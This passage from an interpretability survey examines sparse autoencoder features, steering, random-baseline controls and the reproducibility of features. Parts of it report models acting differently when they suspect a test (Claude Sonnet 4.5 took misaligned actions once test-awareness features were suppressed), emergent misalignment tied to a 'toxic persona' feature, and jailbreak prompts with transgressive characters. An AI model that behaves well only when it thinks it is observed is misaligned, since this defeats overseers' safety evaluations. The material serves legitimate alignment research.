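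The test on jailbreaks is the most specific. OpenAI's o3-mini judged which prompts asked the model to adopt a transgressive character described in detail. The feature's peak activation separated these prompts from harmless instructions with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. The second result is impressive because both kinds of prompt try to make the model misbehave. However, prompts that describe a character in detail tend to be longer, and a longer prompt gives the feature more tokens on which to reach a high peak. Comparing prompts of equal length would control for this.

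The evidence therefore supports "toxic" well, but "persona" less well. The test had no prompts that describe a harmless character in detail, and no malicious text without a speaker. If the feature fired on all malicious text, "toxic speech" would be a better name. The researchers also did not measure whether the steered answers share traits beyond malice, as they should if they came from one character.

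Other results support the explanation but don't establish what the feature represents. Steering the original model toward the feature made it better at predicting the wrong answers in all the bad-advice datasets and worse at predicting the right answers in nearly all the good-advice ones. This explains why fine-tuning on bad advice would strengthen the feature. The feature doesn't simply represent being wrong, because steering with it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors.

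Some evidence for the explanation in terms of characters comes from another model, o3-mini. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, the phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in its written reasoning. This fits the explanation well, but doesn't connect it to the feature in GPT-4o.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses two of these problems. It takes its persona directions from a model that hasn't yet become misaligned, so they can't simply reflect changes that came with misalignment. It also includes a test to separate persona from style, which earlier work on activations had found entangled.

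### Why a good detector may not change the output

Some features mainly carry information about the input to later layers. Activating one artificially may just make the model continue as if the input contained something it doesn't.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes two features from Gemma 2. One fires on the word "primary", and the tokens it promotes most are also forms of "primary". Moderate steering with it produced sentences unrelated to the word, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared. The other feature promotes forms of "hair" but doesn't fire mainly on them, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

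To calculate a feature's output score, the researchers take the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most, steer the model strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and find which of the 20 ranks highest in the model's prediction. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

output score = (1 − r/V)p with steering − (1 − r/V)p without steering

The "primary" feature scored about 0.000005 and the "hair" feature scored 0.81. Features in early layers tended to be good detectors with little effect on the output, and the reverse tended to be true in late layers. Few features scored high on both measures.

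On *AxBench*, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the result for Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing the filtered features with the benchmark's original SAE results, 0.191 and 0.140. Their unfiltered features already scored higher than those, so the filter accounts for only part of the gain.

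Filtering by the score might also discard useful features. Most middle-layer features scored low on both measures, and the toxic persona feature comes from a middle layer. Its effect shows in whole answers rather than in the next token after a neutral phrase. Generating and grading answers for 1,000 features, as Wang and colleagues did, takes far more compute but measures the behaviour directly.

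The strength needed to steer with a feature also depends on how close its direction is to those of other features. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) selected features that fire more often on harmful requests than on neutral text, filtered them by their effect on the output, and found the lowest strength at which each raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose directions lie close to many others tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was −0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B but weaker in most other cases, and closeness to other features didn't predict the actual strength needed.

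The likely reason is that the feature directions overlap. If two directions have a cosine similarity of c, a push of size λ along one also pushes by λc along the other. A crowded feature can therefore get part of its effect from its neighbours, and we may wrongly attribute that part to the concept in its label. Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects, which might have revealed this.

All 300 features they selected in Llama 3.1 8B passed the output filter, and each raised refusals by at least 10 points at some strength. Without a further control, it is hard to tell whether all the features are connected with refusal or the model simply refuses more when any feature pushes it hard enough.

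### Random features as controls

Steering with random features can distinguish these possibilities. If random features have the same effect at the same strength, the effect comes from perturbing the model's activations, not from what the chosen feature represents. The steering tests of the 46 reasoning features did not include this comparison.

The random features have to change the model's activations by as much as the selected features do. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and de Oliveira, 2026) found that the directions of 40 features in one public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B ranged in length from 0.87 to 2.14. Multiplying each direction by the same number would therefore change the activations more than twice as much for some features as for others.

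The source of the random features also matters. Vetter and colleagues read the labels of the 200 features whose activation had increased most in each field, and most had nothing to do with alignment. They picked about 30 per model with labels such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm, and 20% of these caused misalignment when steered. For three of the models, they also steered with 50 random features from the same lists. The table shows the average of each feature's highest misalignment rate, counting only steering strengths that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

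| Model | Features chosen by label | Random features from the same lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Both groups had passed the contrastive selection, so the difference comes mainly from choosing by label. This is good evidence that labels can help predict a feature's effects, even though most of the chosen features failed. The comparison slightly favours the chosen features, because the researchers tried extra strengths for the promising ones. It also leaves out Gemma 3 27B, the model with the most striking result.

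Random controls matter for ablation too, though they can't rescue a test that finds no effect, as with the "keys" feature in GPT-2.

### Awareness of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes the model's safety tests, reports a similar search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely misbehaved in those cases. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, even when it didn't say so.

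Researchers there trained an SAE on a version of the model saved during post-training, then compared an early version with the final one. On several tests of misalignment, the ten features with the largest increases included some related to fake or fictional content, as well as features for programming syntax and for colons in data files. The researchers picked four features, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". An automated system had labelled most features, but people had rewritten the labels of these four.

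To check their interpretation, the researchers steered against the four features, six others found less systematically, and four directions calculated from pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They used 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in over 80% of them and never took a misaligned action.

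Steering against any of the 14 directions significantly reduced these mentions. For some directions, it also led to misaligned actions, mostly in 1% to 5% of scenarios and at most in 8% to 9%. Ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones, reduced the mentions less and caused no misaligned actions.

This makes it unlikely that any strong push would have the same effect, but ten features is a small sample. If a quarter of all features could cause misaligned actions at this strength, a random ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time. The control is also weaker than the one Vetter and colleagues used, because these features came from the whole SAE. Features drawn at random from those that increased most in training would better test whether the labels matter.

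Linking the labels to awareness of being tested requires a further inference. The "fake or suspicious content" feature also promotes the token "fraud", and test scenarios often involve wrongdoing, so steering against the feature might make the model less alert to fraud. One transcript counts against this explanation, because the steered model used forbidden data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. The directions from paired prompts also count against it, because those prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. Anthropic still can't rule out that its directions mix awareness of being tested with good behaviour.

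The effect of steering varied between tests. It led to only one or a few misaligned actions on 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and to none on a test about financial crimes. The researchers also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering, using 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance, so they explain little of the variation in the model's normal behaviour.

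*Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, describes Anthropic's later experiments on Claude Opus 4.5. Steering again made the model mention tests less often, but had little effect on misalignment. Unlike Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 hadn't been trained on scenarios resembling the tests. Hua guesses that it relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

A commenter suggests that steering might reduce the model's tendency to say controversial things as well as its awareness of being tested. The model could then stop mentioning tests while still recognising them, so fewer mentions wouldn't show that the steering had worked as intended.

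## Random baselines and repeated training

A feature can match a pattern well even if its SAE has learned little about the language model. To find out how much of a match depends on learning, researchers repeat the tests on SAEs or language models with random weights. They also train a second SAE and check whether it learns the same feature.

### Known features in artificial data

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data, so they knew which features an SAE should find. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, each with an L0 of 20 and 3,200 features, enough to represent every true feature.

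How well an SAE reconstructs its input is a poor guide to whether it has found the true features. When all the true features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the most common features could be up to 20,000 times as common as the rarest. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

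These percentages count every feature equally, and the SAEs found almost only the most common ones. With the frequencies the researchers used, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 60% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. So the SAEs missed most of the features but a much smaller share of the occurrences. Features for rare patterns are still among those most likely to be missing.

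The failure may also depend on how the researchers trained the SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs of five designs on the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, using the benchmark's recommended settings. After pairing each SAE's features with true ones, Chanin found average cosine similarities of 0.56 to 0.79. Korznikov and colleagues, who calculated the average differently, found only 0.31 to 0.50 for three of their four designs on the same benchmark.

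### SAEs with frozen parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines in which they held some parts at or near random values:

- Frozen decoder: the feature directions are random and fixed, and the encoder trains normally.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction starts at random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder trains normally.
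- Frozen encoder: the encoder's directions are random and fixed. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder train.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Interpretability is the detection score of the features' descriptions, and sparse probing is the accuracy of a probe on a single feature. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

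| SAE | Variance explained | Interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | About 30% of features above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the study's abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the baseline scores for interpretability and causal editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the one for probing comes from the frozen decoder. In each case, the other decoder scored lower.

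The frozen decoder in the table also contains some information about the model. The researchers drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they tend to point where the activations vary most. With uniformly random directions, the decoder's probing score was 0.67.

### What the frozen baselines support

Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines train the whole encoder on real activations, so their high scores on these two tests are not very surprising. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for these tests, and it did clearly worse on both tests.

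Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. For almost any pattern, a few of the 73,728 random detectors will respond somewhat differently to texts that contain it and texts that don't. Suppose, for illustration, that a pattern shifts the activations by 10 standard deviations along one direction, and that the activations vary equally in all 2,304 dimensions. The best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with the right one. The shift along that random direction would be about 0.9 standard deviations, enough to classify about 67% of texts correctly.

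The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. If u is a feature's starting direction, training can move the feature to

v = 0.8u + 0.6w

where w is any direction perpendicular to u. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature is far beyond chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given true feature lying within reach of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a close match, but not a partial one like this.

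A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the share of w from 0.6 to about 0.31. With this limit, the probing score fell only to 0.64 and the causal editing score to 0.68. This is better evidence that an SAE can score well on these tests without learning its directions accurately.

Still, the baselines do not perform as well as fully trained SAEs overall. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per SAE, which makes small differences hard to detect.

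Close scores can also mean that a test is insensitive. Chanin reran the standard single-feature probing test on one unchanged SAE and estimated that scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, although those scores are averages over three runs.

Causal editing has a worse problem, because an SAE that failed completely can score almost as well as a trained one. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and probed at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. A baseline that comes close to a trained SAE on this test may therefore have learned almost nothing, but the test also leaves little room to measure what the trained SAE has learned.

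Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. A researcher who has matched a feature to a pattern can repeat the search on a frozen-encoder SAE. If the best random detector scores about as well, the match isn't evidence that training the SAE helped.

### Features in untrained language models

The language model itself can also be random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They compared the trained models with versions that had random weights. Some of these random versions kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the start of the model).

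The researchers scored automatically written descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained ones. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh random noise, so the same token had a different vector every time. Scores then fell almost to chance.

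The control suggests where the interpretable features come from. Even an untrained model gives each token its own vector and uses the same one every time the token occurs. Suppose z is a list of the tokens or other elements present in the input, nearly all of them zero, and D is a matrix with one direction for each. The input vector is then x = Dz. If a random layer multiplies it by a matrix W, the result is

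Wx = (WD)z

Because z is unchanged, an SAE can find the same sparse elements as before, though their directions are different. Real layers also include non-linear operations, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random non-linear layers may preserve this structure too, or even make the activations sparser.

In one random model, a feature fired on "Christian" both in "Christian leaders" and in the name of Hans Christian Andersen. Its description mentioned religion, but the model contained no information about the word's meaning. Other features fired on "papers" or "trainers", and any of these features would accurately detect its word.

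Training a sparse autoencoder on an untrained model could just as easily produce a feature for the word "wait", and a search for reasoning features might select it. Running the same search on a version of the model with random weights would show whether the match requires anything the model learned.

Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. In random models, features mostly fired on one or a few different tokens, in both early and late layers. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, and some of these features still had accurate descriptions. A feature that covers many different tokens, such as one for Arabic script or code errors, is therefore harder to explain by token identity alone.

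### Whether a feature returns with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then used an algorithm to pair the features of the two SAEs in a way that maximized average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

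Two SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Larger SAEs shared fewer features, while longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

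Features that didn't recur were often still interpretable. One was described as responding to definite articles and other common words in legal language, and this description had a detection score of 0.91. The closest feature in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A researcher looking for legal language would have found a good match in one SAE and possibly none in the other.

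For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature's direction reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the features reappeared nearly every time, and about a tenth almost never did. The overlap is higher than in the earlier study, perhaps partly because this test compared only decoder directions and used smaller SAEs.

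Unstable features, which rarely reappeared when training was repeated, also mattered less to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Removing them did much less damage than removing stable features, even though the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their firing less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Training on more tokens, up to 10 billion, reduced the share of unstable features, but that share levelled off at about 8%.

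Unstable features may still reflect something real that the model represents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in different SAEs lie in much the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space. If the activations spread over a plane, for instance, many sets of directions can describe it, and each SAE may learn a different set. In that case, no single feature is the right one to label, even if the plane as a whole is meaningful.

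They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those features recurred across SAEs, although their descriptions could still score highly. Recurrence therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which interpretability scores could fail to do. But recurrence doesn't show that a feature's label is correct. A feature for one word could recur in every SAE, and a researcher could still mislabel it as a reasoning feature.

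Good benchmark scores don't guarantee recurrence either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of features strictly matched, rising to 29% at 50 million. Even SAEs trained on equal amounts of data share only some of their features, so a 100% match shouldn't be expected.

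### Massive activations and ablation rankings

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the features with the largest ablation effects were less reproducible than others. They ranked features by how much ablating each one worsened next-token prediction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

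The cause is massive activations, extremely large values that occur in a few dimensions and at a few tokens. Models use them to create tokens that attention heads can focus on when no other token is useful. These values are so large that a single direction, the first principal component, can account for most of the variance in the activations. It accounted for 97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

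An SAE can reconstruct this component with one feature that points along it, or with several that each point partly along it and whose other parts cancel out. Training a TopK SAE doesn't penalize the size of activations, so it doesn't favor the single feature. Delisle and Tan call the partly aligned features tiles, and each training run produces a different set.

In an invented example, let p be the direction of the dominant component and w a perpendicular direction. Two tiles have the directions 0.2p + 0.98w and 0.2p − 0.98w, and both have an activation of 250. Together they contribute

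250(0.2p + 0.98w) + 250(0.2p − 0.98w) = 100p

Ablating the first tile leaves 50p − 245w. This halves the dominant component, along p, but also introduces a large component along w. The tile therefore looks very important, even if w has nothing to do with the text. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature perpendicular to p reproduced 88% to 100% of the average ablation effect, which supports this explanation.

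Tiles made up only about 1% of the active features. Across all features, the ablation effect was weakly but positively related to recurrence, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features matter more. The problem is mainly at the top of the ranking, where researchers usually look.

The dominant component also distorts reconstruction scores. If it accounts for a share q of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

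unexplained share of the rest ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − q)

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained.

Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant component before training the SAE and adding it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, they suggest leaving out of the ranking any feature whose squared cosine similarity with the component is at least 0.01. With those features left out, 77.5–96% of the top 50 recurred. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because they had identified the tiles partly by their failure to recur, but removing the component before training gave similar results.

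The corrected rankings also gave better features for steering. The researchers tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top 50 features, without affecting sentences where the choice should stay the same. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they left out the tiles, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively.

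Even with the correction, whole dictionaries aren't reproducible, since between 44% and 68% of all features recurred. The SAEs were also small, with four features per activation dimension, and were trained on 5 million tokens. The problem doesn't affect every model. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred without any correction, so the problem is less of a concern for the ablation results on first-letter features in Gemma-2-2B.
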